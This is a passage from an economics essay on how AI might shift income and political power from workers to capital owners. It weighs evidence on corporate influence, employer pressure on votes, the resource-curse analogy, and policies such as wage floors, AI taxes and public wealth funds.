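The long run here means several generations, and the calculation leaves out taxes, divorces and heirs who spend the money. Other forces can matter more than the labor share. American wealth became more concentrated in the 1980s and 1990s, when the labor share barely moved, because pay became more unequal and share prices rose. So a lower labor share concentrates wealth slowly, and only if capital ownership stays as narrow as it is now.

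### What companies spend on politics

In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics. A company's political action committee, which collects donations from its staff and shareholders, can give a candidate only $5,000 a year. Together, these committees gave a few hundred million dollars per election cycle, while a single farm bill provided many billions. If donations bought policy at that price, companies would give far more than they do.

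Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, reply that donations are only one way companies seek influence. They added up what S&P 500 companies spent on donations, lobbying and politically useful charity in 2015 and 2016, and included estimates of the value of the companies' political connections and their employees' votes. The total averaged $7 million per company, or about 0.05% of revenue, far less than the 5% to 10% that such companies typically spend on research or on marketing. But the median company's total of $2.6 million was about a quarter of what the median chief executive earned.

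Measures of political spending also leave out the influence of threats. A company that could credibly fund a challenger in a senator's next primary may get the senator's vote without paying anyone.

Elon Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 election, or about 0.25% of the combined revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, according to Bombardini and Trebbi. Donald Trump won and gave Musk broad authority to cut federal agencies and staff. One case can't prove that the money bought the authority, but it does show how little a very large political effort can cost relative to the revenue of the companies a person controls.

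Executives' donations follow their companies' interests closely. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research by Edoardo Teso showing that corporate directors and executives give 19% of all federal campaign donations. Their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11% when the member joins a committee that matters to their company. Ordinary employees' donations follow their employers' less closely. According to *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, which covers 12,737 listed American companies from 2003 to 2018, 16.7% of employees' donations went to candidates whom their company's political action committee also supported.

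These patterns show what donors hope to get, which may not be what they receive. Companies can also gain influence without persuading any politician. In a model by Gratton and Lee (2026), a firm makes a large investment that it can't undo, and by the time voters want to regulate the firm, regulation has become too costly. For example, if every insurer in a state had replaced its claims staff with one company's AI, a governor would find it hard to ban that AI, even if the company had never hired a lobbyist.

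### Whose preferences become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known evidence that the rich have more influence over policy than other Americans. Gilens and Page used surveys about 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, Gilens had estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Gilens and Page also recorded where major interest groups stood. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, and that average citizens had little or none.

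The word "elites" is misleading here. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their surveys can't show what those people wanted.

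Families at the 90th percentile of income also want much the same things as families in the middle, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' support for policies. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agree on more than 90% of policies and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree (quoted in Washington Monthly, *To influence policy you have to be more than rich*, 2016). Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questions whether researchers can tell which group caused a policy when the groups' preferences are so similar.

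To separate the groups, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this created the result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when a researcher combines them. Four invented policies show how:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
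|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 30% |

The rich like policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the rich do. Within each pair, the policy with 30 points more support among the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. Across all four policies, support among the poor does not predict adoption, because the average chance is 30% whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor are in favor. Support among the rich still does. Enns also simulated data in which both income groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method wrongly estimated that the poor had almost none.

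The example doesn't rule out greater influence for the rich, though. Half of the poor support both B and C, yet the government is twice as likely to adopt B, which the rich prefer. A similar gap appears in real policies. Enns doubts that this gap is an advantage for the rich, because it also appears for policies that most of them oppose. In 1986, only 17% of people at the 90th income percentile wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million, compared with 6% of the poor. If that cut was more likely to pass because the rich opposed it slightly less, it is hard to call that an advantage for them.

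The statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on this point in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Gelman accepted the criticism of the method but still thought the rich have more influence than other people. Enns agreed that the very rich probably do, but said a study of the 90th percentile can't show how much more influence they have.

Correcting for Simpson's paradox doesn't settle who has influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. Even in simulations where only one group has influence, the corrected method finds it for both. Enns therefore compared the public with interest groups, whose views differ more. Public support predicted whether a policy was adopted about as well as business groups' positions did. On this evidence, business has a good deal of influence for the small part of the population it represents, but ordinary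 voters have some too.

### Employers and their workers' votes

Companies can also try to influence elections through their employees. In an interview for Marketplace's *When companies tell employees who to vote for* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez said that a quarter to a third of American workers report some political communication from their employer. Most of it is probably mild, but his *Turning Americans into Employee Voters* describes letters in which executives at the paper company Georgia-Pacific warned workers before the 2012 election that they might "suffer the consequences" if the company's favored candidates lost.

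Such a warning carries more weight where the company is the only large employer in town. In *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies*, Avenancio-León, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) study whether employers' power over pay also gives them power over votes. In their survey, workers at major local employers were more likely to hear about politics from their employer and to say that this influenced how they voted.

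Their model has a passive and an active channel. In the passive channel, an insurance clerk in a town with one big insurer votes for whatever helps insurers, even if the company says nothing, because the clerk's job depends on its success. In the active channel, the insurer deliberately shapes what its clerks expect, for example by telling them that a new tax would close the office. Workers may then vote against a policy they would otherwise support.

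To measure the effect on real elections, Avenancio-León and colleagues used a shift-share design, which combines each area's earlier mix of industries with later national changes in how concentrated those industries became. If meatpacking once provided 30% of the jobs in one county and 5% in another, and a few companies then take over meatpacking nationally, the design predicts a much larger increase in employer power in the first county, regardless of what else is happening there. The researchers then compare how individuals' voting changed in the two counties.

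More employer power raised turnout among Republican voters. Avenancio-León and colleagues estimate that less employer power could have changed the results of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections by a narrow margin.

That estimate is less dramatic than it sounds, because about 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election and about 230,000 in three states decided 2024, so many small influences could have changed the result. The design also assumes that places with more jobs in the consolidating industries weren't becoming more Republican for other reasons. This is a strong assumption, since many of those industries may also have lost jobs to imports or machines, which can change how people vote. Nor does higher turnout show whether workers voted for their employer's interests because they shared them or because the employer had frightened or misled them.

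The effect of employer power on elections may also depend on the period. Scheve, Serlin and White (2026), in *Market Power and Distorted Democracy in the Progressive Era*, measured how concentrated the steel industry was in each American county from 1880 to 1916. Where steel companies gained market power, fewer people voted, left-wing parties gained support, and legislators moved further from their voters' views on labor and antitrust policy. The companies seem to have gained influence over legislators even as they lost voters' sympathy.

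Both studies describe employers that need their workers. If AI makes clerks easier to replace, an employer's warnings about job losses become more believable, and its influence over their votes could grow. An insurer that has replaced all its clerks can no longer influence votes this way and would have to rely on money for political influence.

### Why oil states can ignore their citizens

One argument about AI and political power starts from what political scientists call rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from selling a natural resource such as oil and have little need to tax their people. A government that depends on income taxes earns more when its citizens are educated, healthy and productive, but one that depends on oil can neglect schools and still pay its army. Such countries tend to have worse governments and slower growth, which economists call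 the resource curse.

Oil doesn't always lead to neglect. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which extends the idea to AI, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two countries that each had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to buy support with public services.

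Economists disagree about whether oil causes bad government. One problem is how to measure dependence on oil. Suppose two countries each earn $8 billion a year from it, and the rest of the economy produces $100 billion in one and $10 billion in the other. Oil makes up 7% of the first economy and 44% of the second. If the second country is poor because its rulers are corrupt, a researcher will find that dependence on oil goes with corruption, even though the corruption caused the dependence.

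Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this in 2011 by following the same countries over long periods, some back to the 19th century. They found no sign that growing resource wealth made countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies that had kept most of the profit.

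Andersen and Ross's answer complicates the comparison with AI, because American AI looks more like oil before the 1970s, when oil income seems to have done less to free governments from their citizens. Private companies own the leading AI systems in the United States, so they would receive the income, and the government would get only what it taxed.

Norway is the standard counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. For that reason, the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Drago and Laine also cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but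 that those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is reassuring for most of the countries where AI companies are based, with the large exception of China.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil. Oil fields run dry, so even a king has some reason to educate people for what comes after, and he needs workers to run the wells and soldiers to guard them. If AI could do all of this work, a ruler would have no economic reason to invest in anyone. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people, as it did in Oman, because rulers could take back what they gave, and AI surveillance and drones could make an uprising hopeless.

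Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader version of the argument. They separate two reasons why governments serve people. One is explicit, such as elections. The other is that governments can't work without people, and AI could weaken this dependence in several places:

- **Taxes.** If AI produces most of a country's output, the government's revenue no longer depends on how well its people are educated or paid.
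- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Machines would remove both limits.
- **Administration.** Officials who apply the law use their own judgment, and can drag their feet when an order seems wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI would use their money to win favorable laws, which would bring them more profit. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and elections could continue while politicians depended less and less on voters.

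The link between military technology and political power has some historical support. Drago and Laine cite research on the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small group of chariot-riding warriors could have good weapons, and that group ruled. Iron was cheaper, so armies could later equip their infantries with it, and power spread to more people. But we can't tell from a general link between weapons and power how quickly AI could replace an army, or what voters would do in the meantime.

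Taxes give a rough measure of how far this process has gone. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes provided about 35% of US federal revenue, individual income taxes 49% and corporate taxes 11%. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income people report. If they account for the same share of income tax, about 68% of federal revenue comes from work. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each raise about a quarter of government revenue on average. Corporate taxes raised 11.5% in 2022, according to Drago and Laine.

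A smaller labor share would reduce the federal government's reliance on workers for revenue only gradually. If the American labor share fell from 60% to 50% with output and tax rates unchanged, taxes on work would still provide about 59% of federal revenue. The labor share would have to fall to about 40% before workers provided less than half. Governments could also reach that point sooner by cutting taxes on wages, which many people would welcome.

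### What strikes have won

Workers have also gained political power by refusing to work. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament to extend the vote to all adult men. This made the electorate about ten times larger, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. A general strike in Finland in 1905 led within a year to all adults, including women, getting the right to vote for parliament.

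American strikes have mostly won economic gains. Pennsylvania coal miners struck for five months in 1902 and got a 10% raise and a nine-hour day. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days until the company recognized their union, the United Auto Workers. The union grew from about 30,000 members before the strike to about 500,000 a year later.

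A strike works by costing the owners more than a settlement would. At the insurance office, eleven clerks produce $6,600 of value added per working day, and the owners keep $2,640 after paying them. If a strike stops all the work, the owners lose the $2,640. If AI can keep 40% of the work going, the office still produces $2,640 a day and pays no wages, so the owners lose nothing. If AI can keep 60% going, they earn more during the strike than before it. In general, a strike costs the owners money only if:

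output during the strike < (1 − labor share) × normal output

The formula leaves out customers who leave for good and what the owners pay for the AI, but it shows how workers can lose leverage long before AI can do their whole job. Something similar happened without AI in 1981, when about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike. The government kept most flights running with supervisors, military controllers and staff who stayed at work, then fired more than 11,000 strikers.

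The formula also implies that a lower labor share makes a strike more expensive for the owners if workers are still hard to replace, because each day of lost output contains more profit. At a firm with a labor share of 20%, the owners lose money on a strike unless they can keep 80% of output going. Samsung's chip workers won very large bonuses in 2026, when wages were a small part of the company's income. Workers' leverage depends more on whether a firm can run without them than on their share of its income.

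### The case that democracy will hold

People who lose their jobs can still vote. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians in most rich countries take great care not to upset them. If AI took work from most adults, they would have a strong shared interest in taxing the owners of AI and plenty of time for politics. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people's economic importance has always supported elections, so nobody knows how well elections work without it. Retired people are weak evidence against this, because they live among workers who expect to retire.

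Democracies have also survived greater concentrations of wealth than today's. Just before the First World War, the richest 1% in Britain owned around two-thirds of the country's wealth. Parliament nevertheless raised taxes on the rich, took away the House of Lords' veto in 1911 and gave nearly all men and many women the vote in 1918. American wealth was at least as concentrated in the late 1920s as it is now, and the New Deal followed. These examples count against the idea that concentrated wealth ends democracy, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because British and American owners then needed millions of miners, factory workers and soldiers.

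Governments can tax capital when wages shrink. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and the companies still drill there. Oil fields can't move abroad, but an AI company can shift some of its profits and build its next data center in another country. It can't easily move its customers, though, so a large country could tax what it sells there. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax AI companies more as the companies grow. They worry that a country that used the money to pay its citizens a basic income could fall behind rival states.

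There may also be more time than the warnings suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organizations change, which is slower. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform. If they are right, governments will depend on workers' taxes and cooperation for longer than one would expect from AI's test scores. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario assumes uninterrupted AI progress.

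The claim that governments stop answering to citizens they don't need is the weakest of the three steps. It relies on a comparison with the resource curse in oil-rich countries, but economists still dispute what causes the curse, and established democracies seem to have avoided it. The claim that wealth buys influence has better support, though nobody has measured how much more influence an extra trillion dollars would buy. The claim that a lower labor share concentrates wealth follows almost arithmetically, as long as few people own most of the capital.

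The claim that governments could ignore voters once they no longer depend on workers is the weakest, but it would matter most if true. Voting to tax the rich or limit campaign spending works only while the government has to respect the vote. The claim would be much stronger if a government got most of its revenue from a few AI companies and could run its police and army with few people. No large democracy is close to meeting both conditions today.

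## Which policies would change the split?

A government that wants workers to get more of the gains can help them win higher pay, tax the owners and pay the money out, or give the public a share of the companies. Policies that work through pay help only while firms still need workers.

### Collective bargaining

An employer with power over pay can hold wages below the competitive level, and a union can push them back up. If the union pushes too far, the employer hires fewer people. *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2026) estimates both effects for public school teachers in Pennsylvania. School districts setting pay on their own would pay 7% less than the best level for society as a whole, while bargaining puts pay 8% above that level. The average teacher earns about 16% more with bargaining than if districts set pay alone.

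The job losses look modest. In a 2025 version of the study, Angerhofer and colleagues calculated that bargaining reduced the number of teachers from about 112,200 to 107,300, or by 4%, while raising average pay by 9%. Teachers' total pay still rose by about 4%. (The 2026 estimate of the raise is larger, so the job losses may be too.)

Total pay rose because schools can't easily replace teachers. When teachers' pay rises by 1%, districts want about 0.7% fewer of them. If AI pushed that figure above 1% in an office job, a raise would reduce total pay.

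Some teachers lose from bargaining even if they keep their jobs. About 28% of districts pay less than they would without unions, because high-paying districts hire fewer teachers, and those they turn away look for work nearby.

### Wage floors when AI can do the job

Under monopsony, a minimum wage can raise both pay and employment. In the earlier example, an insurance office employs 100 clerks at $90,000, and each brings in $112,500. If the law required $95,000, 124 people would want to work there. The office would still gain $17,500 on each clerk, so it would hire more, though its total gain would fall slightly.

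*Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony*, a Washington Center for Equitable Growth essay by Caldwell and Naidu, cites evidence that U.S. minimum wage increases raised employment where few employers competed for workers such as cashiers and stock clerks. It also cites evidence that Germany's minimum wage moved workers toward more productive employers.

AI complicates the result. Suppose the office has a fixed amount of work, enough for 100 clerks, and can buy an AI system that does one clerk's work for the price in the first column:

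| Price of AI per clerk replaced | No wage floor | Floor of $95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 62 clerks at $80,000 | 100 clerks at $95,000 |
| $92,000 | 45 clerks at $73,600 | No clerks |

Without a wage floor, the office has a reason to buy AI even if it costs more than a clerk's salary, because needing fewer clerks lets it cut everyone's pay and keep only those who will stay for less. A floor removes that reason, since every clerk costs $95,000 however many the office employs. But once AI costs less than the floor, the office replaces all its clerks. A union contract that set a minimum salary would have the same effect, so workers need to know the price of AI before deciding what to ask for.

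Few office workers earn close to the minimum wage. Caldwell and Naidu therefore also favor unions and wage boards, which set minimum pay for whole industries or occupations.

### Board seats

In Germany, workers elect some of the directors of many companies. In 2018, Elizabeth Warren proposed that workers elect 40% of the directors of large American companies. A worker on the board could argue for sharing AI gains or for retraining staff before the company buys a system to replace them.

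The best evidence suggests that giving workers a minority of board seats does little for pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares German stock corporations founded before and after a 1994 reform, which ended the requirement to give workers a third of the seats in new corporations but kept it for older ones. Worker directors did not raise wages or rent sharing. Companies with worker directors invested more, and capital's share of their income was higher, so the seats seem to cost owners little.

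### Making it easier to leave

About one in five American workers has signed a non-compete agreement, which bars them from joining a rival for a time after leaving. Limiting these agreements costs the government almost nothing and gives workers better options elsewhere. In *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Lipsitz and Starr (2022) found that hourly pay rose by 2% to 3% after Oregon banned the agreements for hourly workers in 2008. Caldwell and Naidu cite research showing that strict enforcement also lowers the pay of workers across the state border.

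Employers say they need non-compete agreements to protect trade secrets and to recover what they spend on training. The Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on them in 2024, but a federal court struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Johnston and Makridis found larger pay gains from AI in states where people often change jobs, so limits on non-competes could matter more as AI spreads.

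Governments can also offer wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when someone moves to a lower-paid job. If it paid half, a clerk who went from $90,000 to $80,000 would get $5,000 a year for a limited time. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied an American program for people aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those just old enough to qualify went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years than those just too young. Wage insurance would help less if AI lowered pay in every job the clerk could move to.

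### Antitrust

Regulators have traditionally asked whether a merger would raise prices, but a merger can also leave workers with fewer employers to choose from. Caldwell and Naidu cite a study by Prager and Schmitt, which found that hospital mergers lowered pay for workers with skills specific to health care in places where few other hospitals could hire them. Caldwell and Naidu want antitrust agencies to check mergers for this effect and to have more money to investigate employers that agree not to hire one another's staff.

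Berger and colleagues estimate that employers' power in the United States lowers output by 21% and people's welfare by 7.6%. Antitrust could recover only a small part of this, because employers' power comes mostly from workers' attachment to their jobs. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, concentration among employers holds down pay for several million workers, a small part of the American workforce.

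More competition among the firms that use AI gives customers a larger part of the savings, as in the example of the insurers.

### Taxing capital more and work less

The American tax system encourages firms to replace workers with machines and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that taxes take at least 25% of the return to work but about 5% of the return to equipment and software. They calculate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4% and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Anthropic also argues that the tax code favors equipment over training, and lists taxes on automation as an option if AI causes measurable job losses.

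The main objection to taxing owners more is that they may invest less, which would lower productivity and pay. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) found in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* that German workers bear about half of local business taxes through lower wages. A tax on profits above a normal return should do less damage, because the investment is still worth making after the tax.

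### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Wossnig lists several American proposals to tax this business. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on token fees to support displaced workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should prioritize token taxes and outlines audits to enforce them.

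Wossnig summarizes a reply to Cuban by Dave Friedman, who objects that a token doesn't measure anything of value. Each company designs its own system for dividing text into tokens, so it could report fewer tokens for the same work. Friedman also says token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge equal to 10% of today's price would be 20 times the price a year from now.

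Taxing revenue, as Amodei suggested, avoids these problems, but Friedman's last objection still applies: a tax on American suppliers would favor foreign ones. To prevent that, the government would have to tax sales to American customers wherever the supplier is. Robot taxes raise similar difficulties, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites skeptics who think these taxes would be hard to define and administer.

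A tax on AI use discourages helpful uses along with harmful ones. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile only when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That hasn't happened on a large scale.

### Why a profit tax raises too little at first

Governments could tax AI companies' profits to compensate the workers AI displaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows that if one company makes all the AI, its profits are at first too small to cover this compensation but later become large enough.

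Their model has clerks, whose work AI can also do, and engineers, who can build AI or work elsewhere. The price of AI sets a ceiling on clerks' pay, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. When AI first becomes worth using, the company selling it makes little profit, because it sells little and can charge barely more than AI costs to make. The lower price still cuts the pay of every clerk, including those who keep their jobs.

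I solved Jackson and Kanik's numerical example at several levels of AI productivity, where 1 is the level at which AI first becomes worth using:

| AI productivity | Fall in clerks' pay | Part of the loss that the AI company's whole profit would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 37% |
| 4 | 31% | 77% |
| 5.9 | 38% | 100% |
| 8 | 44% | 119% |

Before productivity reaches 5.9, the government has to raise the rest of the money elsewhere. In the model, it can tax engineers, because at every stage their pay rises by more than clerks' pay falls. If several companies compete to make the AI and earn no profit, the tax needed peaks at 25% of engineers' pay when productivity is 4, and falls to 9% when productivity reaches 100.

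Breaking up an AI monopoly makes the economy richer but lowers clerks' pay before taxes and transfers. Competition makes AI cheaper, so at a productivity of 4, clerks lose 50% of their pay, compared with 31% under monopoly. Antitrust action against AI suppliers would therefore help these workers only if the government also shared the gains with them.

The model assumes that nobody works less because of taxes and that the AI company has no research costs to recover. Those costs would delay developers' taxable profits even further. A tax on all corporate profits would raise money sooner because it would also cover chip makers such as NVIDIA.

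### Public ownership

If AI could do all work, wages would be too small a share of income to spread the gains. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect a growing share of income to go to the owners of computers and robots, which take longer to build than software takes to copy. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would then require either broader ownership of this capital or a tax on it that funds a basic income for everyone.

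Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since 1977. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026 (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review*, 2026). It paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, for a total of $685 million, and also pays for 50% to 60% of the state's operations (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the payments had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

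The fund holds about $126,000 for each person it pays. A national fund of that size per person would need about $43 trillion.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the stock would be worth $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of that a year would give every American more than $1,000. If share prices halved, so would the payment. A commission would use the shares to vote on company decisions. If the companies paid shareholders less than 5% a year, the fund would have to sell stock to make the payments and would gradually lose those votes.

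*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports a poll in which most Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the government would gain control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The Congressional Research Service has warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026).

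President Trump has also discussed public stakes in AI companies, and his administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But Stan reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in companies like OpenAI (*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026).

Countries without large AI companies have no such stock to take. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), British MP Liam Byrne proposes a national fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns.

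### Shares for workers

Employee shares and profit-sharing also change who receives capital income. France requires firms above a certain size to share part of their unusually high profits with staff, and in 1990 it lowered the threshold from 100 employees to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) found that the change raised labor's share at the newly covered firms by 1.8 percentage points. Investment and productivity did not change, and lower-skilled workers gained the most. At the insurance office, 1.8 points would be $2,700 a year per clerk.

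This is the most direct evidence I know of that a law can change the split without much damage. But profit-sharing gives nothing to the people a firm didn't hire, and most of it goes to workers at firms that are already doing well, as with the bonuses at Samsung's chip division.

### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) bases its recommendations on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the company wants more Americans to have government-backed investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. People could draw on these accounts when they change careers, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Anthropic also supports wage insurance and training grants. At 10% unemployment, its priority is larger unemployment benefits, and beyond that it suggests new taxes, a basic income or public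 wealth funds. Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026).

Unemployment may be the wrong trigger, though, because labor's share of income can fall without much unemployment if employers hold down pay or hire fewer young people. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that governments should also watch wages and the labor share.

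The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas early and exploratory. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies give public funds 5% of their equity. If the plan covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, it would pay each American about $100 a year.

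### The cost of offsetting one percentage point

US gross domestic income is roughly $32 trillion a year. If labor's share of it fell by one percentage point and total income stayed the same, about $320 billion a year would move from workers to owners.

Workers lose X minus the tax they would have paid on it. The government loses that tax but collects tax on the owners' extra income. If t is the tax rate on wages and k the rate on capital income, the government needs:

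new revenue = (1 − t) × X + t × X − k × X = (1 − k) × X

The tax rate on wages cancels out. If owners pay 20% on the extra income, the government needs $256 billion a year, or about $750 for each person in the country. That is more than half of what the federal corporate income tax raised in the 2025 fiscal year. The table shows how far some of the proposals would go:

| Source of money | Per year | Part of a one-point fall it would offset |
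|---|---|---|
| 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue | $2 billion | 1% |
| 10% levy on Anthropic's revenue | $7 billion | 3% |
| 5% payout from Altman's proposed stake | $35 billion | 14% |
| 5% payout from Sanders's fund | $350 billion | 137% |

Levies on every AI supplier would raise several times more than the policies in the first two rows, but still not enough to compensate workers fully. If workers bore half of a new corporate tax, as in Germany, the government would have to collect about twice the $256 billion to compensate them fully.

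If output also grew by 2%, total pay would stay about the same, and the government would need new money only if it wanted workers to keep their old share. AI's effect on the labor share through wages since 2022 was at most roughly 0.4 percentage points, and offsetting an effect that large would cost about $100 billion a year.
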